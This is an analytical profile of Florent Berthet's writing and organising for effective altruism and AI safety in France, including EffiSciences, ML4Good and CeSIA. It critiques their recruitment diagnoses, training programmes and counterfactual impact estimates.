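# Florent Berthet's writing on community building and AI safety in France

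## Who Florent Berthet is and what the written record contains

Florent Berthet is an organiser who has spent years building the effective altruism and AI safety communities in France. Berthet co-founded EA France, the country's effective altruism association, and later directed EffiSciences, a non-profit that steers students and researchers towards pressing global problems. In 2024 Berthet co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, usually called CeSIA). Berthet has published little: one co-written report, one co-written account of EffiSciences' first programmes, some writing in support of fundraising, and scattered comments. Most of it is about how a small field gets the people, institutions and money it needs.

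### The ideas behind the work

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Its main organisations date from the 2000s and 2010s, but the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces its ideas back further, to philosophers such as Peter Singer, who wrote "Famine, Affluence and Morality" in 1972. Much of the movement's public argument takes place on the EA Forum, a community blog and discussion site that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports. The Forum opened in 2014, according to its *Effective Altruism Forum* entry, and a rebuilt version with its own staff followed in 2018, the year of Berthet's one post there.

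Part of the movement works on existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The most commonly cited sources are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. People who prioritize this work tend to reason that almost everything of value lies in the future, so losing it would be far worse than any setback from which humanity recovers.

In an EA Forum comment, Berthet explains why speeding up economic growth looks like a poor way to improve the far future. If a better use of resources raised today's growth rate by 1%, the value of the far future would not also rise by 1%, because most of that value will depend on a few major events that have little to do with present conditions. Berthet's example is the launch of self-replicating probes across the universe. Faster growth now might bring the launch forward slightly, but it would not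 make the launch go any better.

The comment doesn't explicitly rank existential risk above growth, though its reasoning suggests that ranking. It also depends heavily on the claim that the great events of the future are nearly independent of growth today. Berthet says this seems likely but gives no evidence for it. If richer societies handled dangerous technology better or worse than poorer ones, growth would matter again.

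The EA Forum's *AI safety* entry defines AI safety as the study of ways to reduce the risks posed by artificial intelligence. In practice, the term covers both technical research and policy work, and mostly concerns severe harms from advanced systems. Field-building means bringing people, institutions and money into a field rather than doing its research. For example, a mathematician who looks for flaws in an AI training method is doing AI safety research, while the person who ran the course that got the mathematician interested was field-building. Nearly all of Berthet's known work is field-building.

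### From EA France to CeSIA

EA France, or Altruisme Efficace France, is a non-profit in Paris. According to makesense's *Altruisme Efficace France* page, it aims to help people who want to do as much good as possible for the world, and to help them coordinate. Its founding date is unclear, but Berthet was signing as its co-founder by 2018.

That year Berthet was also one of five people who started Good Growth, a consultancy for effective altruist organisations. It grew out of a study of the organisations working on existential risk. Berthet and another of the five, the freelance digital marketing consultant Oliver Bramford, summarised the study for the EA Forum in *Bottlenecks and Solutions for the X-Risk Ecosystem*. They reported that the consultancy had already begun helping some organisations.

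EffiSciences began later, in January 2022, according to *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023). Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, described it as a university student group when recommending a grant of $9,600 for programmes to interest students in research on existential risks. Its known co-founders are Jérémy Andréoletti, who trained in evolutionary biology, and Siméon Campos, later of SaferAI. Berthet appears in the documents as its director and never as a founder. By June 2023 EffiSciences had four employees and about twenty volunteers, and it worked on biological risks and climate change as well as AI.

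ML4Good, a ten-day residential course in AI safety, began inside EffiSciences in 2022. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who ran the AI safety unit there until 2024, designed the curriculum and led the first courses in France. Groups in Switzerland and Germany soon copied the format. Ségerie (2026) says in a curriculum vitae that the course has been repeated more than twenty times worldwide. ML4Good has since become a separate organisation.

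CeSIA was the next offshoot, and its own documents give different start dates. In a 2024 funding proposal, CeSIA said that EffiSciences had established it in May 2024, but in the announcement that introduced it to a wider public late that year, it gave March. Perhaps the team began work in March and EffiSciences made the project official in May, though nobody involved seems to have explained the gap. CeSIA did not become a separate legal entity in either month. When a would-be donor asked how to contribute after the proposal had closed, Berthet replied that CeSIA still operated under EffiSciences' legal structure and would do so until it registered as its own non-profit.

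CeSIA's announcement lists the creation of ML4Good as the beginning of CeSIA's own work, although the first courses took place about two years before CeSIA existed. That is fair enough as a description of the team, since the people at CeSIA and EffiSciences were largely the same, but the two organisations cannot both count those courses as separate achievements. EffiSciences also had projects outside AI. It published an undated appeal for money to run a training course on biological risks, and had 5,000 euros of its own to contribute.

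CeSIA's emphasis has moved toward policy since 2024. Ségerie, its executive director, describes a team of seven in 2026 with separate French, European and international programmes, all on policy. *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, a CeSIA recruitment notice that a colleague of Berthet's posted in spring 2026, gives the aim for the following eighteen months as replacing AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones.

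Berthet's own position in 2026 is harder to establish, because the last dated evidence of Berthet's role is the late-2024 announcement. It lists Berthet as chief operating officer and co-founder, while the 2024 proposal lists Berthet as head of operations, which is much the same job as chief operating officer. Neither Ségerie's curriculum vitae nor the recruitment notice mentions Berthet, but neither includes a staff list, so the omission doesn't show whether Berthet's role had changed.

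### What Berthet wrote, and with whom

The 2018 report is the earliest substantial text. Berthet and Bramford call it a voluntary self-study project and name themselves its principal investigators, with strategic advice from Konrad Seifert and Max Stauffer, the co-founders of EA Geneva. They reviewed the existing literature and interviewed more than twenty people, including staff at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, heads of small independent projects, and people hoping to enter the field. They wanted to find out what was holding the field back, and concluded that it was short of senior people and projects worth funding.

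The two authors do not say which of them wrote what, and they kept the interviews anonymous, so a reader cannot tell how much of this is Berthet's own opinion and how much is his co-author's or an interviewee's. They describe their recommendations as "subjective analysis of largely qualitative data". They also had a stake in the result, because one recommendation was that organisations should invest in an experienced professional services team, and Good Growth existed to provide such services. They disclosed this in the same post. It does not make the diagnosis wrong, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

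Berthet's fifteen comments on the EA Forum are the clearest evidence of Berthet's personal views, because they have no co-authors. In one, about how hard it is to get a job in effective altruism, Berthet proposes an online platform for joint projects and experienced mentors for growing organisations. Both ideas closely resemble proposals in the 2018 report, so at least that part of the report seems to reflect Berthet's own views.

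The other comments vary in length and subject. Several are only a line or two long, including a request for a spreadsheet, a question about shorter fellowships, and a pointer to older lists of project ideas. One advertises a job at the EA Hotel, a residence in Blackpool, England. In it, Berthet uses "we" for the employer without explaining the connection. Another repeats the investor Vinod Khosla's claim that livestock takes up 30 to 50% of all land and that meat grown without animals could free most of it for forests. Berthet also thinks that spending on anything to do with extraterrestrials is probably a waste because there are probably none nearby, and links to a Quora answer that explains the reasoning. The longest comment is about how to encourage dedication among effective altruists without frightening off newcomers.

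Only two of the fifteen deal directly with AI safety, and both are very short. In one, Berthet asks what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group in California, hoped to achieve in five years. In the other, Berthet suggests a name for a research platform. None of the fifteen is about EffiSciences, CeSIA or the work of EA France. Berthet did not write a Forum post about any of these either, and the 2018 report remains the only post on Berthet's profile there.

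Other people wrote about effective altruism in France on the EA Forum. For instance, Louise Verkin's February 2023 announcement of EA France's translation project appears there under the heading *Effective altruism in French*. Berthet's comments on the forum are easy to attribute but contain little about the French work. Most of the information about that work is on two other websites, mainly in texts that several people worked on.

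The first of these sites is LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI where many AI safety researchers publish. Léo Dana, Ségerie and Berthet published the account of EffiSciences' AI safety unit there on 30 June 2023, with help from five other people, including Andréoletti and Campos. They wrote it to report on about a year of courses and events, advise people doing similar work elsewhere, and attract money and partners. The account uses "we" throughout and does not specify who drafted which part. Because Ségerie was the main teacher, the detailed lessons about what works in a classroom probably owe more to Ségerie than to Berthet. Berthet's signature shows agreement with the whole account but is poor evidence that any particular idea in it came from Berthet.

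Manifund, the second site, is where projects publish funding proposals and donors question them in public. EffiSciences' appeal there is undated, but EffiSciences describes the LessWrong post as recent and expected its existing money to last until the end of April 2024, so the appeal dates from the second half of 2023 or the first months of 2024. EffiSciences names Berthet as director in the appeal, and Manifund lists it among Berthet's own projects. The appeal is also written as "we", but it is reasonable to hold Berthet responsible for its contents, because Berthet was the director and posted it under a personal account.

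The CeSIA proposal of 2024 is also a collective text, with five people on its team list, but the discussion underneath makes it more useful. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked whether such a small and new organisation was trying to do too many things at once. Berthet replied by name and at some length, conceding part of the point and defending the rest. This reply is the nearest thing to a personal argument from Berthet about AI safety in France. Berthet was speaking for an employer and had something to gain. The budget marked three salaries as already wholly or partly funded, but Berthet's salary as head of operations was not one of them, so the proposal was in effect asking donors to pay for it. That does not discredit the reply, but it makes the concessions more credible than the assurances.

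The late-2024 announcement of CeSIA, also on LessWrong, lists Berthet among the staff but does not appear on Berthet's author page there, which holds only the EffiSciences post. It is best read as the organisation's statement of its plans. As a co-founder, Berthet presumably agreed with those plans, but may or may not have helped write the announcement.

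## What holds a field back: the 2018 report and the forum comments

In October 2018 the field of existential risk had plenty of willing people and, Berthet and Bramford thought, plenty of money. They said its two bottlenecks were shortages of senior people and good projects, meaning that these shortages limited progress so much that adding other resources would help little. They considered a project good if it had a high expected value, that is, if its likely benefits clearly outweighed the harm it might do.

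### What twenty interviews can show

The literature review turned up few numbers, so the conclusions rest mainly on the interviews. Interviews can show how people in a field explain its problems, and can reveal mechanisms that statistics would miss, but they are much weaker evidence for ranking those problems. Berthet and Bramford don't say how many interviewees thought senior staff were the main shortage, and the answer probably depended on whom they asked, since the head of a large research centre would notice vacancies and the leader of a small project would notice a lack of money. The report also doesn't mention interviews with anyone who had considered the field and turned it down, although one of its main claims is about why such people stay away.

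They were confident that their general analysis was largely correct, and "very confident" that it missed subtleties. They said their framing might have neglected the danger of people with the wrong values becoming powerful in the field. It might also have neglected location, including whether the field needed new hubs in more countries, which later became central to Berthet's case for France.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used much the same method in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). He summarised more than 25 one-on-one conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers whose names he could not share. The 2018 report's method was therefore not unusually careless, since people in the field have often had to rely on private conversations to learn about it.

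### Why senior people came first

Berthet and Bramford ranked four areas for improvement. Recruiting senior people came first, followed by the supply of high-value projects, turning research into policy, and recruiting junior people. They wanted work on all four to continue but thought the first two were limiting the others.

Junior people need supervision, and the few people who could supervise them were already doing research, recruiting, writing grant proposals and talking to policymakers. Attracting more newcomers would leave more people waiting for a supervisor without producing much more work.

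The reasoning about policy is less complete. The authors argue that policymakers won't listen to a field without credibility, and that credibility comes from excellent research, which requires senior researchers. But they also say that policy work "may be extremely urgent", because the AI safety community could lose its chance to be heard as voices with more authority join the debate. They think policy work could start before anyone has firm recommendations, by building relationships and getting officials used to thinking about different levels of risk over longer periods. These arguments for starting early fit awkwardly with policy's third place in the ranking, especially as CeSIA later made policy its main activity.

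The 2018 report called a lack of credibility perhaps the greatest risk to the whole effort. The field was young, its research did not fit existing disciplines, and many people found its subject far-fetched. A senior machine learning researcher who moved into AI safety would be taking a career risk and giving up a well-paid job making AI systems more capable. The field needed senior researchers to gain prestige, but it was hard to attract them without it.

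Berthet and Bramford proposed a twelve-month project on human resources, branding and partnerships for the leading organisations, which does not quite match this diagnosis. If excellent research is the main source of prestige, the obvious way out of the loop is to help existing researchers produce more of it. Good recruitment might bring in the first few senior people and reverse the loop, but better branding would not improve the research. A commenter made the more modest suggestion of giving senior people better executive assistants. Someone who described working in the field's leadership replied that such help had made a large difference at several points.

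### Money, trust and the forecast

According to the 2018 report, larger organisations had more trouble finding people than money, while small projects had the opposite problem. Funders had money for small projects but could not tell which ones were good. Checking a small project takes a lot of work, which the sum at stake may hardly justify, so funders relied on people they already knew and on those people's recommendations. This saved time but favoured long-standing members of the community over talented newcomers.

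Berthet and Bramford wanted to make projects easier to judge. Their second twelve-month project would have produced written guidelines on what makes a project valuable, a central database of promising ideas and a team to help people develop them. They also imagined an online platform where applicants would score their own plans. The database would address a real problem, since experts had published many lists of ideas but nobody had an organised way to match those ideas with people. Self-scoring looks less useful, because applicants have an incentive to score themselves generously and a funder would still have to check the scores.

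The authors' consultancy, Good Growth, offered to do much of this work. In the post, they asked funders to donate so that the recommended projects could begin, and asked the heads of organisations to get in touch about their needs. In the longer run, they hoped to do research and consulting in all four areas and to track the field's progress. They were therefore proposing a lot for one organisation to be trusted with: identifying the problem, working on it and measuring the results.

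Their forecast about senior talent appears twice, in slightly different forms. In the conclusion, they suspect that senior talent will remain the central bottleneck for no more than three years if the field devotes suitable resources to the problem right away. In the overview, they omit this condition and say that the shortage will probably last another two to three years. They don't say in either place what would count as the end of the shortage.

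The later evidence on the three-year forecast is thin and mostly unfavourable. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 Forum post, the AI company OpenAI had about seven researchers on its scalable alignment team out of some 400 staff, and would have liked more, but few great researchers were working on the problem. The shortage of management experience may have eased sooner. In a comment on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, a Forum member, guessed that the shortage of leadership and management experience had "somewhat resolved", and added that Todd probably knew better. The forecast was probably too optimistic about researchers. In fairness, the field never made the effort that the first version depended on, although 80,000 Hours did start headhunting for effective altruist organisations, as one of its staff announced in the comments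 on the 2018 post.

### Objections in the comments

The sharpest objection to Berthet and Bramford came from a commenter whom another participant calls Eli. Eli cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who seemed enormously valuable for reasons that no CV would show. Plenty of people had Christiano's technical knowledge, but Eli had almost no idea how to find others who could think about the problem with the same originality. A recruitment drive would tend to select for what is easy to measure, such as degrees and technical skill, and miss the originality that mattered.

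A commenter who had screened candidates in finance and AI disagreed. AI safety researchers need to turn vague intuitions into precise problems and be their own harshest critics, and this commenter thought an interviewer could judge both fairly easily from someone's past work and a conversation. Another participant, apparently called Ben, answered that Eli was talking about the very best researchers, such as Einstein or Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A measure that separates good candidates from poor ones may not help to pick out the best of the good. Eli accepted that a skilled interviewer could spot talent but doubted that anyone could build a system that did this at scale.

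Eli's point is a problem for the 2018 plan in particular, because the authors expected most senior hires in the short term to be people who already had the right skills and credentials. If the rarest researchers don't have outstanding credentials, hiring this way could fill management posts without producing the work that gives a field prestige. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes the same difficulty for applicants. Some people are capable, but "unassessably so", and each credential they miss makes the next one harder to get.

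The report required "exceptionally good judgement" of every senior hire, and two commenters asked what this meant. Bramford probably wrote the reply, since it is written on the team's behalf and is not among Berthet's fifteen comments. It describes good judgement as a thorough understanding of effective altruist ideas, a practical sense of the consequences of one's actions, and a careful attitude to risk combined with the imagination to see how a plan might fail. According to the reply, the best test was to work with the person, preferably for several months.

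This is clearer than the original phrase, but it worsens another problem the authors had identified, that hiring favoured established members of the community. The first requirement for a senior post was now a thorough knowledge of that community's ideas, which would put accomplished outsiders at a disadvantage. So would a long trial, for anyone who could not afford one. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* who had spent more than twenty years in public health described a related experience. Several people in the field had told the commenter that former government employees were too rigid for it, although public health work often means making decisions quickly with poor information.

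One of the two commenters who had asked about judgement also challenged the report's account of funding, citing the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects. Its manager, Nick Beckstead, was at the centre of the trust network, yet for a year the fund had given little justification for grants that, in the commenter's view, an average donor could have chosen without help. The commenter argued that if this was how the network performed, guidelines and databases would only patch something that needed replacing. Replies on the report's behalf answered the commenter's questions about expertise and values, and admitted to having no definition of expertise in existential risk, but nobody in the thread addressed the point about the network. This is a serious omission, because all the report's remedies for small projects assume that the same funders will keep making the decisions.

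### Rejected applicants

In early 2019 an anonymous Forum member described applying for 20 jobs and grants over a year, mostly at effective altruist organisations, without getting an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, had eight peer-reviewed publications, and had spent seven to eight weeks of full-time work on the applications. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* became one of the most upvoted posts in the Forum's history, partly because many readers had been hearing that the movement was desperate for talent.

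The story is close to what the 2018 report would predict, though it seems to contradict it, because a field without enough senior people can't make use of its junior ones. The person who managed Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts wrote in the comments that the supply of talent was strong but the organisation's ability to deploy it was weak. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet described a similar problem in 2023, a shortage of internships.

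Besides the project platform and the mentors, Berthet suggested in his comment on the post that employers publish the number of applicants for each job, that the community create more organisations, and that people stop dividing jobs into "EA" and "non-EA" when the difference is a matter of degree.

The anonymous applicant also asked employers to publish how many people applied and how many received each "personal" invitation to apply, having mistaken such invitations for a sign of being halfway to an offer. But Open Philanthropy's recruiter said that some recent hires would probably not have applied without encouragement, and people like that might give up if published numbers showed several hundred other applicants.

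The call for more organisations met more resistance. A commenter named Denise replied that the community was growing faster than its organisations and would continue to, so it was a mistake to keep steering committed people towards a few employers. Denise wanted stronger networks within ordinary professions instead. Berthet agreed that more jobs would not be enough, pointed out that the suggestion about "EA" and "non-EA" jobs already covered this, and described the work of the movement's own organisations as "only the tip of the iceberg". That is a fair defence, but neither of them mentioned that new organisations need experienced people to run them, and Berthet and Bramford had said such people were missing. Sending applicants to jobs elsewhere avoids this problem.

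Another participant in the thread returned to the problem of trust. A few hundred people who know one another can hire through friends, but thousands cannot. The movement could help newcomers get to know people, or rely less on acquaintance and more on ordinary credentials. Berthet's platform for joint projects takes the first approach. The second would be fairer to strangers, but it is open to Eli's objection that credentials miss the rarest ability.

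### Dedication

In May 2018, five months before the report appeared, Berthet had considered what makes people commit to a cause. He was prompted by a post, *The Importance of EA Dedication and Why it Should Be Encouraged*, in which Joey (2018) thought that the movement had become reluctant to ask people for sacrifices. A donor on an average salary will usually find it easier to give 20% instead of 10% than to double their salary. In direct work, Joey argued, dedicated staff choose research topics for their importance rather than their interest, and hire the best applicant rather than a friend.

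Berthet thought the debate rested on a false choice. "Effective altruism should stay fun" is a statement about psychology, and "effective altruism is a moral duty" is a statement about philosophy, so a person can accept both. Berthet thought telling people to be more dedicated was about as useful as telling them to be more motivated, and preferred to treat dedication as the result of having the right work. Borrowing from the Japanese idea of ikigai, Berthet described this as work that a person loves, is good at, can be paid for and knows the world needs. Berthet therefore advised reaching more people who would enjoy the work, headhunting and training them, finding more ways of doing good, and funding more projects. Much of this reappears in the 2018 report.

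Berthet offered no evidence for the theory and asked whether anyone knew of a science of dedication. Some of the other comments support the theory. One person lost dedication because conditions changed. They had counted high dedication as a major asset, but now felt that it hardly mattered because the movement had more money and worried more about doing harm, which left fewer useful things for a keen volunteer to do.

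But Joey had already given a reason to think that encouragement also works. People judge what sacrifice is normal by looking at those around them, so if a community treats someone who gives half their income the same as someone who gives a tenth, fewer people will give half. Berthet doesn't answer this in his comment. Good conditions may well explain why people stay committed, while social expectations affect how much they give, and an organiser could work on both.

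### Growth and the far future

The comment on the far future addresses the more basic question of what the movement should be trying to achieve. It responds to *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, which presents a hypothetical choice between two ways of spending 0.1% of the world's GDP. One immediately raises the value of the world by 1%, and the other reduces the chance of extinction a century from now from 10% to 9.9%.

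If value keeps growing at a steady rate for billions of years, growth is the better option, because it makes every later moment 1% better, while reducing the risk of extinction adds only about 0.1% to the expected total. If value levels off once civilisation has found the best use for its matter and energy, growth only makes that happen slightly sooner, and reducing the risk of extinction is much better. The author thought steady growth was at least plausible, because there are so many ways to arrange even the atoms of the Earth that no civilisation could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

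Berthet claimed too much by extending the example of the self-replicating probes to the case where improvement never stops. With growth of 3% a year, a one-off gain of 1% amounts to reaching every later stage about four months early. If value keeps compounding at that rate after the probes leave, launching four months earlier makes every later date about 1% better, which is the gain Berthet denied. The four months become trivial only if value eventually levels off or grows much more slowly. *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism* attaches the same condition to the case for speeding up progress.

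Berthet claimed that the decisive events have little to do with present conditions, but presumably meant only that the rate of growth has little influence on them. Taken literally, the claim would also make it pointless to work on those events now. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* contains a more careful version of the idea, in which society could settle into any of several lasting states and early actions may change which one it reaches.

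The original post also contains a practical worry that Berthet's comment does not address. People who care about health in poor countries may leave a community that regards their work as negligible. If someone found a convincing argument for growth ten years later, the people best able to act on it would already have left.

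## How EffiSciences trained newcomers and counted its results

EffiSciences focused on students in its first year of AI safety work, although Berthet and Bramford had ranked junior recruitment last of four priorities in 2018. In June 2023, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reported that its courses and events had reached 700 students, and that 30 of them were turning their careers towards AI safety research or field-building. They had tried seven formats in about a year and openly described which ones had worked badly.

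### From a first talk to a first project

Dana and colleagues call their model ExTRA, which stands for exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment. Students first hear why advanced AI might be dangerous, then learn enough machine learning to work on the problem, and then start research that might make AI systems safer. In 2023 EffiSciences worked mostly on the first two steps. It planned to take on research interns and leave the last steps, especially promoting concrete AI governance measures, to other organisations.

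Introductory talks, the simplest kind of exposure, had little effect. About 250 students heard one, and about ten were still in contact with EffiSciences when the account appeared. The team blamed the lack of a fast feedback loop and concluded that engaging people seems to take one-to-one contact. They still thought talks could help EffiSciences become known at a school before proposing something bigger. Talks for researchers, with speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went better and led to some collaborations.

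In October 2022, about 150 students came to a hackathon, where teams wrote code against the clock to keep an AI system reliable in conditions unlike those in its training data. A second hackathon on the same topic ran remotely for two months with the Collège de France. Three students became highly involved in AI safety as a result. The organisers had spent about €12,000, or €4,000 for each of the three, and thought they could have done much better with the time and money. They said they would now hold a "thinkathon" instead, so that students would spend the time thinking about the risks of AI rather than coding.

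EffiSciences also hosted four hackathons designed by Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research events. These required almost nothing beyond booking a room, and they suited students who already had some training. Teams from EffiSciences won three prizes, but by June 2023 none had finished and published their work.

### ML4Good and what came after it

Dana and colleagues considered ML4Good their best programme. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees spent ten days together, usually in a rented lodge in the countryside. For the first part of the camp, trainees did about seven hours of technical work a day. They started with the basics of PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning, and went on to build a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. In the evenings they discussed the AI safety literature and heard from researchers. Towards the end,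 they did more reading and small projects of their own.

Thirty-six people attended the two French camps, and 16 of them were highly involved in the field by June 2023. The camps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each highly involved person, which is half the figure for the hackathons.

The camp borrowed much of its content from MLAB, a longer and more expensive bootcamp. Dana and colleagues shortened it because they thought most of the benefit came from getting people started. In their experience, this "kickstarting" mattered at least as much as training, because students needed to understand that they could be doing meaningful work within two years. They expected study groups and hackathons to provide the rest of the training afterwards.

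EffiSciences' experience with study groups suggests that a camp can start people off and still leave many of them unable to continue alone. In November 2022 the organization set up four groups of five people, most of whom had already attended an ML4Good camp, to work on AI safety projects with little supervision. The groups that met remotely had trouble scheduling meetings and soon stopped having them. Some participants gave up for lack of time or motivation, and although the groups could ask for help, they didn't. Dana and colleagues recommended giving such groups a weekly curriculum and some mentoring at least every three weeks. Friday meetings at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris were more successful. They started with a talk and a discussion, then participants spent the afternoon working side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 a week.

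### The counterfactual full-time equivalent

Dana and colleagues compared programmes using a single measure, the counterfactual full-time equivalent. In principle, the organisers estimate how much of a full-time job each participant will put into AI safety, subtract what they would have put in without the programme, and add up the differences. A student who goes from nothing to half-time work counts as 0.5. So does someone who now works full-time but had a 50% chance of doing so without the camp.

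Dana and colleagues credited the two French camps with a total of 7.4, or 3.7 per camp. They described this as 3.7 new people starting full-time work on AI safety after each camp. That description is too strong, because sixteen people who work part-time, or who might have entered the field anyway, can add up to 7.4 even if none of them is a new full-time worker.

By their figures, 36 participants at €900 each cost €32,400, or about €4,400 for each of the 7.4 counterfactual full-time equivalents. The real cost was probably higher. Carolina Oliveira, one of ML4Good's two full-time staff at the time, told Gergő Gaspar in a later interview that a camp cost about €30,000 on average, which is €1,500 per participant for a camp of about 20. Staff were the largest expense, and Oliveira thought the early camps had probably cost more than later ones because nobody had yet set up the routines. This is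 hard to reconcile with €900 per participant unless that figure left out much of the teachers' and organisers' time. At €1,500 per participant, the same result would have cost about €7,300 per counterfactual full-time equivalent.

The 7.4 is also a forecast by the people who ran the camps. It covers only "the coming months", which is too short to distinguish a career from temporary enthusiasm. Dana and colleagues count people as highly engaged if they do policy work or an internship, but also if they write blog posts, study further or help teach AI safety courses, so a student who reads textbooks full-time counts as much as a researcher with a post. Someone who goes on to teach next year's course counts too, though this only helps if some of *their* students eventually go on to work other than teaching.

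EffiSciences had no comparison group, which is normal for this kind of work. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an EA Forum audit of 17 programmes, not including ML4Good, found that none had published a comparison with people who had not taken part. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had only asked its participants about it.

The audit also points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. The EffiSciences measure covers only the first condition. The second matters a lot here because Dana and colleagues complained that there were too few internships. If ten trained students are already competing for one place and an eleventh wins it, the field gains only the difference in ability between the eleventh and the student who would otherwise have won.

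Dana and colleagues give two different totals for the year and don't reconcile them. They report 30 students who were changing their careers in their summary, but 43 highly engaged people, whose work adds up to 23 full-time equivalents, in their results section. The totals may differ because the 43 includes some of the organisers, as the results have a separate entry for founding the AI safety unit that covers its founders and volunteers. They also don't make clear whether the 23 is counterfactual, because they describe it as the time these people spend working. If it is, the two ML4Good camps produced only about a third of it.

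### Later figures for ML4Good

A later assessment of ML4Good covers many more people. Ségerie, who co-founded the programme, reported in an EA Forum comment that about 186 of 340 alumni now work in AI safety. Participants estimate that about half of this work would not be happening without ML4Good. Ségerie puts the cost at £9,000 per full-time equivalent of this additional work and considers that very competitive.

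Half of 186 is 93. If that means 93 full-time jobs at £9,000 each, total spending would be about £840,000, or nearly £2,500 per alumnus, well above the €1,500 in Oliveira's interview. Either the £9,000 includes the cost of running the organisation between camps, which would make it more complete than the €900 figure from 2023, or the counterfactual work adds up to far fewer than 93 full-time jobs.

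Ségerie had expected the first camps to do exceptionally well because they drew on a pool of promising people that had built up over years, and was surprised that the later ones did about as well. The later camps appeared to do slightly better, with 55% of alumni working in AI safety, compared with 44% who were highly involved in 2023. But the intake had also changed. The early camps took mainly students, some of them completely new to the subject. By the time of Oliveira's interview, each round attracted 130 to 150 applications, and staff chose about 20 people, largely for their motivation and plans. ML4Good (2026) looks for applicants who have already taken a first step into AI safety, such as a university course. If a camp selects people who intend to work in AI safety, many of its alumni will do so even if the camp made no difference.

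Asking the participants only partly solves this. They may not know what they would have done otherwise, and they are likely to be generous to a camp that 98% of them would recommend, according to Ségerie.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, got a much lower counterfactual share with a stricter method. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates of that year's course were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. BlueDot compared graduates' 2022 career plans with their 2024 survey answers, and judged that only 20 of the 105 new entrants would not be in the field without the course. It thought it had helped the other 85 find good opportunities or do better work.

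Twenty out of 105 is 19%. If the same share applied to ML4Good's 186 alumni, the counterfactual number would fall from 93 to about 35, and the cost of each would rise from £9,000 to about £24,000. A residential camp may well change more lives than a course people fit around other commitments, so 19% could be too low for ML4Good. Still, it would not be safe to treat the estimate of half as more than the participants' opinion.

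ML4Good could get a better answer with fairly little effort. It usually interviews about 40 people for 20 places, so about 20 narrowly miss out each round. The audit proposes using them as a comparison group and checking how many accepted and rejected applicants are working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Much of this information is already on public profiles, though the programme would need a proper basis for using old applications this way. One camp is too small to show much, but Oliveira mentioned 12 camps in a single year.

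In the comments on the audit, some readers wanted programmes to go further and choose at random among their best applicants. A commenter from MATS, a well-known research fellowship, objected that AI was only a few years from human level, so even slightly weaker cohorts would be too great a loss. Looking up past applicants avoids that problem because nobody loses a place.

Ségerie adds that the figures leave out the communities that alumni have founded, at least 12 so far. Ségerie's example is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which started in July 2024 and has grown to more than 350 members and six full-time AI safety roles. *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*, a funding appeal, reports five members in full-time roles, including directors, which roughly matches the six. But the group has also placed eight of its members in ML4Good, so adding its results to ML4Good's would count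 some people twice.

### Universities and the French language

EffiSciences brought AI safety into French universities through the Turing Seminar, an accredited course. Ségerie taught it in ten two-hour sessions, which started with what current AI systems could do, then covered how they might cause serious harm, and ended with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The course ran in the MVA master's programme, which Dana and colleagues call the most prestigious in France for AI, and at two leading French research schools, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay.

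Forty students attended the seminar. Five were looking for further training afterwards, and two were going to teach the course the following year. Dana and colleagues admitted that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people", partly because many of the best students wanted internships in France and could not find any in AI safety. They valued it mainly for the credibility it gave them with universities, and encouraged organisers elsewhere to email a few universities to see whether one would host something similar.

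Three courses at three institutions are good evidence that this can be done. It is less clear whether it is worth doing, since the gain in credibility is the organisers' own impression. The advice also assumes that a group has someone who can teach machine learning at master's level, which most student groups probably don't. Shared teaching materials make this easier. EffiSciences was writing a textbook in 2023, and CeSIA has since reported that institutions use its materials semester after semester. That shows demand for the materials, but not how many students change their plans after using them.

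EffiSciences also ran a one-day version of the seminar with less technical detail. Three of these training days reached 45 students. Each day cost only about €100, for food, but also took work to prepare. The organisers considered the days a good way to find candidates for ML4Good.

The training days used French slides, and EffiSciences put French recordings on YouTube. For the bootcamps, however, the organisers decided to teach in English and accept candidates from other countries, and they were impressed by the people who applied. ML4Good now teaches all its camps in English.

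This division makes sense in a country where English is not the main language. People who have never heard of AI safety are easier to reach in their own language, while those who want to do research will need English for most of the papers and many of the jobs. But a camp in English for applicants from all over Europe is no longer a French programme in the same sense, even when it takes place in France, and its results are weak evidence of how many French students it has brought into the field.

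How to work with academia also depends on the country. In France, research on AI ethics was better established than research on AI safety, so Dana and colleagues wanted to meet researchers in neighbouring fields and make it easy for them to adapt their work. An organiser in another country might start with a different field. The advice on mentoring study groups and talking to students individually should apply almost anywhere.

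### Which people, and for which jobs

Dana and colleagues advise organisers to optimise for a very small number of people, because internships and doctoral places are so scarce that only the most able and determined will get one. They think organisers can recognise these people in advance, because they are exceptionally bright, exceptionally motivated or both.

This partly conflicts with their own measure, because a student who is already motivated is more likely to enter the field without help, which makes the counterfactual effect smaller. Promise may also be harder to recognise than they suggest. The audit cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again in retrospect. The two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Those 60 were already in the field, so the ratings don't show that selection is useless, but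 they suggest that it can easily miss the very best people.

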